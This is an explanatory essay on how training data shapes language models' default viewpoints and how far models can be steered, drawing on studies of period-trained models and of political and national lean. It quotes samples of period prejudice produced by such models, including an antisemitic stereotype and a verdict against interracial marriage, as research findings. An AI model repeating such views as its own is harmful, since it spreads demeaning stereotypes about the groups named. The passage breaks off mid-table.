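# Whether language models can be steered to any viewpoint, and how far biased training data undermines trust in their judgement

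## What a language model learns from text, and what it means to steer it

A large language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it has received. It is a neural network, which means its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network on a very large collection of human writing, including books, news articles, encyclopedias, forum threads and computer code. Many people now use chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look into medical, historical and political questions.

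Human writing favours some views over others, so a model that learns from it may favour them too. A user can also tell a model to argue for a view it does not express by default, and a developer can retrain it to make that view the default. This possible bias and the ability to steer a model both affect how far people should trust its judgement on contested questions.

### Predicting the next piece of text

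Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, known as the context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this probability as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce a longer text, the surrounding software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

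During training, the network computes probabilities for each next token in real documents, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it received, so the penalty is 0.69 for a token given 50% and 4.6 for a token given 1%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If nine in ten documents repeat a mistake, and the context gives no clue which kind of document this one is, the network minimizes its average penalty by giving the mistake a probability of 90%.

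But predicting text well takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires a way to multiply, and that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama. A network that has learned only to predict text is called a base model. It may continue a question with an answer, or with more questions if the text is most likely a quiz sheet.

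Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, human or AI ratings of its answers, or tasks whose results a program can check. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The model first learned to predict the text of about four terabytes of loosely filtered documents, mostly from the web, which took 90% of the computation for pre-training. The other 10% went to a cleaner collection of 180 gigabytes. Post-training began with three gigabytes of example dialogues, from which the model also learned by predicting the next token. It continued with 810 megabytes of data on preferences between answers and ended with mainly mathematics and code. The dialogues and preferences together make up about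 a thousandth of the text, but they have a large effect on the assistant's character.

### A mixture of authors

Many people wrote the training text, and they contradict one another. Within a single document, one author usually keeps to one set of opinions. A network can therefore predict the rest of a document better if it picks up from the opening what sort of author is writing. That suggests a simple description of what a base model learns, where a viewpoint is a connected set of factual beliefs and values from which someone answers questions:

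P(text | context) = Σ P(viewpoint | context) × P(text | viewpoint, context)

The sum covers all viewpoints, and each term is the probability of one viewpoint given the context, multiplied by the probability of the text given that viewpoint. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses an integral instead, because its hidden variable is an author's whole state of mind, including emotions and goals. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, gives a simpler version for writing styles, with one term per author, weighted by how prevalent that author's style is.

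To see what an uneven mixture does, suppose the training text contains a dispute about whether a country should build new nuclear power stations, and 70% of the authors are in favour. Suppose too that supporters answer "Yes" to the bare question nine times in ten, and opponents one time in ten, perhaps because a few of them would accept a particular design.

| Viewpoint | Weight | Chance of "Yes" | Product |
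|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Against | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.66 |

When the prompt gives no hint of who is speaking, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 66%. The viewpoint a model expresses without such a hint is its default viewpoint, and a model has a lean if its default answers consistently favour one side of a contested question. Software that draws answers at random with these probabilities will return "No" about one time in three, but software that always takes the most probable answer will return "Yes" every time, which makes a 70–30 split among the authors look unanimous. Researchers often switch off the random draw to make their results repeatable, as Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* when they put bills, court cases and survey questions to 43 models.

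The network still stores the opponents' case. Suppose the prompt opens with "As someone who has marched against reactors since the 1970s", words that are twenty times as common among opponents as among supporters. The weights on supporters and opponents move from 70 and 30 to roughly 10 and 90, and the probability of "Yes" drops to 18%, although the numbers inside the network haven't changed. Less obvious features of a context matter too. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the language of the prompt accounted for five times as much of the structured variation in political neutrality as the choice of model did.

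The model's own output also becomes context. If the model randomly draws "No" as its answer to the bare question, the opponents' weight rises from 30% to 79% before the next sentence, and the rest of the answer will probably read as if an opponent had written it.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-authors believed one set of propositions, B-authors believed a different set, and O-authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no labels to show who had written what. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% a B-author and 36% only an O-author. A linear classifier, reading the network's internal activity at the fifth token, identified the type of author with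 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for A-articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So a network can store incompatible viewpoints, keep them mostly separate, and produce one of them on demand, though this encyclopedia was far tidier than the internet.

Shanahan and colleagues developed the same idea for chatbots the following year. They compare a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits those answers equally well. In their account, a chatbot plays characters the same way, starting with a range of possible characters that the conversation narrows. They add that a system with hidden notes could write its object down and stick to it. Marks and colleagues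 of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, credit the idea to both papers and several other writers, and add that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

Treating a language model as a mixture of human authors is a fairly good approximation for base models. Kang and colleagues compared text from people and from models using a measure called MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two collections are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections of conversations. Their post-trained versions scored substantially lower, and Kang and colleagues argue that these models are no longer simple mixtures of human authors because the personality in their answers has become largely independent of the context. The study used open models of modest size, and a high MAUVE score shows only that a model covers the range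 of things people write, not that it gives each viewpoint the right weight.

The equation also leaves things out. It describes a model's output, and Shanahan and colleagues decline to say whether anything inside the network corresponds to a list of characters. Some text has no single author with settled opinions. Models also fail to stay in character, partly because they know too much. Kang and colleagues report that models struggle to "unknow" facts that the person they are imitating would never have learned, which makes it hard to simulate a pupil who is stuck. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account of assistants is, and they leave open whether the network has sources of agency apart from the Assistant character.

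### Four meanings of "bias"

Research on language models uses the word "bias" for at least four things, and a model can have one of them without the others.

Training text covers political views unevenly. Ceron and colleagues sampled about 474,000 documents from the main OLMo 3 collection and used two other language models to classify them. The classifiers labelled 3.84% as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77 to 1, and the rest as neutral, a class that was mostly non-political text. On test documents, the classifiers missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones, so the real ratio may be somewhat higher.

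A model's answers can also differ from the opinions of a population. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models with people in 66 countries and regions on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. The models stated what percentage they would assign to each answer. A model scores 1 if its percentages match the population's, and the score falls as more of the percentage has to move, or has to move further along the answer scale, to make them match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 against the United States and 0.79 against Egypt. On a question with four options, this means its answers would have to move an average of about a third of a step to match the American ones and nearly two thirds of a step to match the Egyptian ones. Bias in this sense has to be measured against a named population, since no model can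 match both Americans and Egyptians where they disagree.

Statisticians use "bias" to mean a departure from the truth, where an estimate differs from the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. It names France, the winner in 2018, as the reigning champion. This can happen even if the training text didn't favour France, because the text ends before Argentina's win.

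Finally, a model can fail to be even-handed by treating requests from different sides unequally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from two opposing positions, such as an argument for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. An automated grader then compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

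Equal treatment, however, is only one idea of neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares two online encyclopedias, follows Wikipedia's policy and defines neutrality as presenting significant viewpoints in proportion, without exaggerating fringe views. An article that gave a fringe theory half its space would treat the two sides equally but break that rule. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term for much the same reason, because it usually means distance from neutrality, which has no clear definition. Ceron and colleagues prefer "stance" because readers tend to take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting.

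The same answer can be judged differently by different standards. Suppose that burglary in some country fell last year, that 60% of adults there believe it rose, and that most of the articles in a model's training text describe a crime wave. If a user asks which way burglary went and the model says it fell, the answer is true, but it contradicts both majority opinion and the uneven coverage in the training text. One answer cannot show whether the model is even-handed. A tester would have to request the best case for tougher policing and the best case against it, and compare the responses. If the model wrote a full essay for one and refused the other, it would fail the test even if every sentence in the essay were correct.

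### Voicing a view and holding it

Steering a model means moving its answers toward a chosen viewpoint by prompting it, retraining it or changing its internal activity. Steerability is how far, how reliably and in which directions a given method moves those answers. Both definitions concern only answers, and leave open whether a model that answers as a libertarian would also holds libertarian views.

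Aldahoul and colleagues study only a model's answers and treat its ideology as a pattern of expressed positions, much as political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from recorded votes. In their main tests, they told each model to respond as a voter, a Supreme Court justice or a member of Congress, and attributed the resulting ideology to the model in that role. On their account, a model has many distributions of answers, which vary with the role and the instructions, rather than a single underlying ideology.

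Shanahan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the base model has no beliefs or voice of its own, and that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". Andreas had similarly argued that when a model learns from authors who disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about a disputed proposition, because the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates in a given context. Both arguments are strongest for base models. After post-training, an assistant presents much the same character to everyone. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to discuss that character's beliefs and values, as one would with a character in a novel, but are wary of attributing them to the network.

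Part of this dispute is about what counts as a belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids this question by using the term "quasi-belief" for a state that one can attribute to a system from its behaviour without deciding whether it has a mind. He locates quasi-beliefs in the thread of a particular conversation rather than in the abstract model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adopts his distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it.

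Behaviour can help show the difference. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a model as holding a belief when its answers to related questions are consistent. This separates honesty from accuracy, since a model may hold a false belief and report it faithfully. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. Consistency is only one part of belief depth, which is how far a claim functions like ordinary knowledge in a model. Belief depth covers whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally as true.

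We also need to separate factual beliefs from values. Andreas borrows a standard scheme in which a belief is an estimate of how the world is and a desire is a ranking of ways it might become. Observations shape an agent's beliefs, while its desires influence its actions and need not reflect anything it has observed. Two economists may agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate but disagree on whether the higher pay is worth the job losses. A prompt that asks for "a socialist's answer" usually changes both beliefs and values, and readers may not be able to tell from the answer which change produced it.

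The claim that a model can take up an *arbitrary* viewpoint therefore has two readings. On the weak reading, the model can voice any viewpoint well enough that people who hold it would recognise it as theirs. On the strong reading, the model can reason and act from any viewpoint throughout, even in tasks where nobody mentions the subject, and without using knowledge that people with that viewpoint would lack. A model that succeeds on the weak reading may still fail on the strong one. In simulations of human trust, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compared models' stated beliefs about how certain people behave with the models' own behaviour when playing those people. The two differed systematically, even when the stated beliefs were plausible. The experiment covered only beliefs about how people behave, which are a small part of any worldview, but the strong reading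 requires the same consistency between statement and action.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, a common case for distrusting the judgement of language models comes to this.

1. Models reproduce the biases of their data. On contested questions, a model's default answers lean the way its training text leans. "Bias" here starts as uneven coverage and ends as a lean in the answers, and the premise asserts a cause: had the coverage leaned the other way, the answers would have too.

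2. Models can be made to adopt any belief system. For every viewpoint there is some prompt, retraining or internal change that makes the model take it up. This is compatible with a default lean, because in the mixture picture the lean reflects the weights under a bare prompt, and steering changes the weights. The argument needs the strong reading of "arbitrary". Barristers can argue either side of a case, and nobody infers from this that their private judgement is worthless.

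3. So a model's judgement is poor evidence. An answer supports a claim to the extent that the model would be more likely to give it if the claim were true than if it were false. If the training text and the person doing the steering settle the answer whatever the facts are, the two probabilities are equal, and hearing the answer should leave a listener's opinion where it was.

4. Feedback from the world might repair this. Outcome training rewards a model according to what happened, whether or not anyone liked the answer, and so could make the answers depend on the facts again. To correct views inherited from text, the improvement would have to carry over from the questions with known outcomes to the other questions that people ask.

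## Models trained on the writing of a single period

The causal claim in the first step of that argument is hard to test on today's chatbots, because nearly all of them learned from the same modern web and then went through post-training designed for present-day users. Period models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, allow a cleaner test. Their developers replace the whole training distribution, the pattern of what the text says and how often, and do not set out to teach the opinions that result. If such a model gives the answers of 1910, the text is much the likeliest reason. (Some researchers build period models for another purpose, to see whether one whose text ends in 1900 can rediscover later physics.)

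### How talkie and TypewriterLM learned

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The researchers chose this cutoff because works published before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States.

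Levine and colleagues also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The modern model did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 cut its advantage on knowledge questions by about half, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. The researchers suspect that poor scans and a different range of subjects explain much of the remaining gap. They planned to release a larger model, roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3, in summer 2026, but two studies from September 2026 still used the 13-billion-parameter version.

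*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff, the last year before the First World War. Its training corpus holds 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. Because old text is scarce, the researchers trained the model on this corpus about two and a half times.

Both teams checked the cutoff by measuring how improbable descriptions of dated events were under their models. They used the training penalty described earlier, converted to bits and divided by the length of the text. Talkie was tested on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Its penalty rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines and found a similar rise around the cutoff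 of each period model they plotted. The penalty for Llama 3.1, a modern model of about TypewriterLM's size, stayed nearly flat across three centuries of events.

They also asked the models directly what each event was and when it happened. The post-trained talkie answered correctly for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the better version of TypewriterLM for 6.2%. For events after the cutoffs, no model exceeded 0.1%, or 0.9% if the year didn't have to be right. The low figures for later events partly reflect weak memory, since a model that recalls only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff would probably also miss most of the later ones that had slipped into its training text.

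### Moral verdicts and prejudice

A model with no information about 1950 does not necessarily reflect the outlook of 1930. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, therefore compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned old survey questions into sentences that stopped just before the verdict. A 1936 Gallup question, for example, became a sentence about a wife who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. The model supplied one word of judgement and then a reason. The researchers drew 25 completions for each of twelve items and gave priority to the side that came up most often.

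The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve items. On marriage between people of different races, the answer chosen to represent talkie was "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Talkie also answered that the death penalty for murder was justifiable. Other items covered contraception, abortion, sex before marriage, homosexuality and women in high political office. On euthanasia and spanking children, talkie's answers differed from one sample to the next, falling on both sides, as would be expected if the writers in its training text had disagreed.

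Yakura and colleagues chose the twelve items because they were contested, so ten out of twelve is not an estimate of how much of morality has changed since 1930. Four came from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972, and the search for these started with the questions whose answers had changed most. A list that included theft, perjury and arson would probably show far more agreement.

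GPT-5.5 took no side in 94 of 300 draws, so the researchers restricted it to two options. In some of the ten disagreements, GPT-5.5 may therefore have given a verdict only because it was forced to, whereas talkie gave its verdict freely. The two models also differ in size and post-training, as well as in training text. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that talkie's web-trained twin would be a better comparison.

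Models trained on period text also reproduce its prejudices. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase of the time, the two larger models both continued it as an antisemitic newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced a stock figure of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a population study, inventing numbers that contradicted each other within three lines. But when Kocur gave the same model the opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", it wrote a birth notice.

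To test the larger model without leading prompts, he collected 2,577 of its continuations of neutral openings. A word list flagged 320 of them, or 12.4%, as mentioning a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of these in random order and judged three to be prejudiced. That suggests about one neutral continuation in a hundred contains prejudice, but with so few readings the true figure could easily be 0.4% or 3%. Automated judging didn't resolve this uncertainty, because the rates from five modern language models differed by a factor of 6.3.

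The contrast between the two prompts fits the mixture of authors described earlier. The writers who used a heading like "The Jewish question" were not a random sample of Polish journalists, and prompting with that heading gives them more weight in the mixture. A prompt that names the topic shows what the model can produce about it, while neutral openings show how often the subject comes up and in what tone.

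In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875 and mapped fifty words by how similarly the model represents them internally. "Progress" was near "empire" and "dominion". In BERT, an older model trained on modern text, it was near "improvement" and "machine". This suggests that the training text shaped the associations, but BERT also has a different design, which could explain some of the difference.

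They also read meaning into the model's mistakes. When the model responded to the word "computer" by describing a diseased lung, they traced a path from calculation through mortality statistics to illness. A small model could have written the same description by drifting off the subject.

### Later facts and modern manners

Modern text gets into old collections through wrong catalogue dates and through reprints with new introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger version also contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running series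 that the catalogue had dated by its first year.

Kocur's audit shows why a simple word search isn't enough to find later text. He could safely exclude the 331 documents containing "Hitler", but "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and the year 1989 in an old encyclopedia was a misread 1289. After removing 3,733 documents, including duplicates, he estimates that known later text still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. That text includes a translation of Proust from the late 1930s. He warns that more may remain, because a later text without modern words or dates would pass his checks.

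Keeping modern information out of the corpus also lowers the quality of its text. The most accurate software for reading scanned pages now relies on language models, and Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts. Older software makes so many errors that models trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning of the output raised the figure to 70%.

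Leaks of later text probably affect a model's knowledge of facts more than its outlook. One document can supply a fact that no other document contradicts, but outlook depends on the overall mix of training text, which a few tenths of a percent of later text can hardly change. Luo and colleagues are more cautious, noting that later social values may also have leaked in and are hard to detect because a tester has to elicit and judge specific answers.

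Modern habits can also enter through post-training, because ready-made example dialogues are modern. Levine and colleagues began with instructions and answers derived from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old books with a regular layout. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie toward those rated higher. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues concede that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After the process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote listicles, a format familiar from the web.

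It is harder to know whether the ratings changed talkie's opinions, because Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie in their study as instruction-tuned in one place and untuned in another. If Claude's preferences did influence the twelve verdicts, they more likely pulled talkie toward present-day views than away from them. In that case, ten disagreements out of twelve would understate the effect of the training text.

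Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's answers by filtering its post-training data word by word. Each answer in that data draws on a passage from before the cutoff, and a program rejects the answer if it contains a word or number that the passage lacks. The program exempts a short list of function words, such as "the" and "thou", and makes some allowance for word endings and scanning errors.

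The restriction doesn't cover the questions. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 pairs, and human reviewers checked them for knowledge from after the period. A version of TypewriterLM trained on these pairs then wrote questions for a much larger set. A modern model filtered that set down to 287,860 pairs, so the result still partly reflects a modern model's judgement of what makes a good exchange.

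A phrase can also express a modern idea even when all its words are old. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 1888 medical textbook that calls the ventricular stroke the "real cause" of blood flow. A present-day chatbot calls the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver". Both of the chatbot's words existed in 1888, but the phrase is rare before 1960, and it implies that there may be other causes, while the textbook's phrase implies only one. A check on single words would miss this if the source passage contained both "primary" and "driver".

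The restriction may have made TypewriterLM a less skilled assistant. In paired comparisons, its better version won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a period model less than half its size that was trained on answers written freely by modern models. But GPT-4o mini judged the comparisons, and as a modern model it may favour answers that sound modern.

### Training on a period and imitating it

Asking a modern chatbot to write as if it were 1910 is much cheaper than training a model on writing from that period. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). They gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to estimate when prose was written most often placed the results in the twenty-first century, and twenty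 example passages worked no better than one.

They also retrained a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on about 200 passages from the period. Experts then tried to pick the one genuine passage from four answers to the same question. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, the retrained model's answer 30% of the time and GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time. Random guessing would have picked each answer 25% of the time.

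Chatbots have since become much better at this. *Chronologic* is a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a setting, such as a history of Indian education published in 1922 by an Indian nationalist. To measure date fidelity, a program estimates a date for each answer, and a model scores 100 if the errors in those estimates resemble the program's errors on genuine passages. Other scores measure whether a passage fits its setting and whether factual answers are right for the time.

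| Model | Date fidelity | Authenticity | Fit to the setting | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 54.4 | 32.6 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| talkie, post-trained | 87.7 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 19.6 | 5.7 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1, retrained on period prose | 98.9 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 99.3 | 23.7 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on modern text, matches the style of a requested date more closely than talkie, which was trained almost entirely on historical text. Talkie's answers sound about 13 years too modern on average. Its corpus spans many decades, probably with more text from the later ones, and training on all of them does not teach a model to tell 1840 from 1920. Talkie also struggles to follow the benchmark's instructions, which lowers its other scores.

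The scores in the authenticity column come from a second program, which separates genuine period prose from machine imitations. Underwood and colleagues advise giving these scores little weight because retraining raises them so easily. Human readers can also misjudge authenticity. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked two literary scholars to distinguish Victorian excerpts from passages generated by their model, the scholars judged the genuine excerpts to be machine-written 45% of the time. One scholar rejected a Dickens passage because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was a phrase from the 1990s.

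Talkie does better when it is scored on the probabilities it assigns to possible answers instead of on the answers it writes. Underwood and colleagues measured whether each open model gave the highest probability to the genuine answer or to one of several wrong or anachronistic alternatives. On questions with a missing sentence or phrase, talkie's base model favoured the genuine text 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its web-trained twin. On knowledge and inference questions, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. Since the twins share a design and a computing budget, this is the most direct evidence that the training text causes the difference. However, many of the answers are long enough for style to decide the result, so the test is clearer evidence that talkie has absorbed the period's writing style than that it has absorbed the period's opinions.

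A model imitating a past period also has to leave out what was learned later. In the 2025 study, up to 20% of the answers from some models contained giveaways, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914. Recent models avoid most of these, but their answers still caricature the past, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" and women who are too pious. Kocur's largest model contains almost no information about later events. When he had it complete a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and described it as a union of dynasties.

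Period models come closer to the strong reading of "arbitrary viewpoint" than prompted chatbots do, because they lack most later knowledge. But training one takes billions of words, so no one could build a model like talkie for a viewpoint that left little writing, such as that of a village sect.

### From print to opinion

People readily treat a period model's answers as information about the people of the time. In the main experiment of Yakura and colleagues, 240 participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, before and after talking to either talkie or GPT-5.5. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. Participants often asked talkie about race, women's rights and homosexuality, topics on which the past differs most visibly from the present.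 Yakura and colleagues warn that such a model does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

Polls offer only a weak check on talkie's verdicts. The Gallup questions start in 1935, after talkie's training text ends, and some relevant ones came much later, such as those on abortion (1962) and sex before marriage (1969). Talkie's verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of eight items, but random guessing would match five or more about 36% of the time. The mismatches are hard to interpret because opinion may have changed between 1930 and the poll, or printed text may never have reflected public opinion.

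Printed text probably differs from what people of the period thought, because few people wrote for publication and libraries kept only part of what they wrote. In Grigorian and Yaghoobian's Victorian corpus, masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one, and parliamentary and legal papers make up 37% of the documents. Nearly four fifths of the text in Kocur's corpus comes from the digital collection of one library in Kraków. Most of his documents are issues of periodicals, so a complaint that a newspaper printed every week appears in it many times. Historians allow for such imbalances when they work in an archive, but they can't do the same for a model's answer, because it comes without a source.

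Yakura and colleagues suggest a test that needs no polls. Researchers could continue training a period model on one person's writings up to a given date, then compare its answers with what that person wrote later. This would directly test whether a model can extend a known outlook to new questions, at least for people who wrote a lot.

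## Where a chatbot's political and national lean comes from

Period models show that different training text produces different default answers. The lean of today's chatbots could have come from the pre-training text or from post-training. Early research mostly pointed to the pre-training text. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reported that the slant of a model's training text predicted its behaviour on contested topics.

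Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on where a chatbot's lean comes from. Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions on domestic policy closely follow their training text, in most cases even before post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that most base models barely favour one country over another, and that the preference appears during post-training.

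### Political text and political answers

Ceron and colleagues counted 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's main training collection. They also sampled the training text of two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because the three models' collections don't overlap. For OLMo 3, they could also examine post-training data.

| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
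|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

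The classifiers behind these figures identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a test set of news, and 81% and 89% in a set of web documents. Correcting only for these misses would raise the ratio of 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3. Neutral documents wrongly labelled left or right could move the ratio either way, and even a small error rate could matter because about 94% of the documents are neutral. But Ceron and colleagues also made a count without a classifier, using the known leanings of the news outlets in the collections, and it tilted left too.

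Such a ratio is a poor measure of lean on any particular issue, because left-leaning and right-leaning documents often cover different topics. The left-leaning ones dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Ceron and colleagues therefore picked eight policy issues, among them a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration, and used a language model to label whether each political document supported or opposed them. A collection's score on an issue is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. With 80 in support and 20 opposed, the score is +0.6.

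The researchers scored the models on the same issues using 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They presented each statement in six versions, including paraphrases and reversals, and paired each version with twelve instructions. They collected 30 answers for each combination of version and instruction, or 2,160 per statement, and averaged them into a score between −1 and +1.

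The last step was to check whether the issues the text supported most were also the ones the model supported most. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a collection. It was 0.92 between the OLMo 3 base model and its main collection, and rose to 0.96 after training on the example dialogues. Pythia was the exception at 0.66, too low to rule out chance, and many of its answers were invalid.

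Each of those correlations is based on eight data points, and for Falcon 2 the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve some version of OLMo 3. A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the positions are, so a model whose positions were all half as strong as those in its text would still score 1.

A larger difficulty is that the positions expressed in the four pre-training collections were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.96. No model in the study learned from text with a markedly different pattern of opinion, so the study can't show how such text would have affected the answers. Ceron and colleagues say that their result is an association. It is what one would expect if the text shaped the answers, but evidence that changing the text changes the answers has to come from elsewhere, such as the period models.

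### Choosing between countries

Bladon and Bent compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three are Western: Mistral from France, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4 from the United States. The other four are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Zhipu's GLM 4 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5.

The models read short accounts of incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. The model must answer "A" or "B" to say which country acted more justifiably, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each letter. They fill the two roles with every pairing of eight countries.

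A model might favour whichever country comes first or whichever one is defending itself, so the researchers swapped the countries' order and roles. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should switch letters between the two questions, whereas one that tends to answer "A" will not. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this check reliably enough for the main analysis, though a looser standard that kept 75 showed leans in the same directions.

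Results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other, so zero means no preference. The Qwen base model scored −0.15 for China, which is odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance of siding with China. The post-trained version scored +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by about 21.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Shift | Post-trained, after written reasoning |
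|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | −2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | −0.37 |
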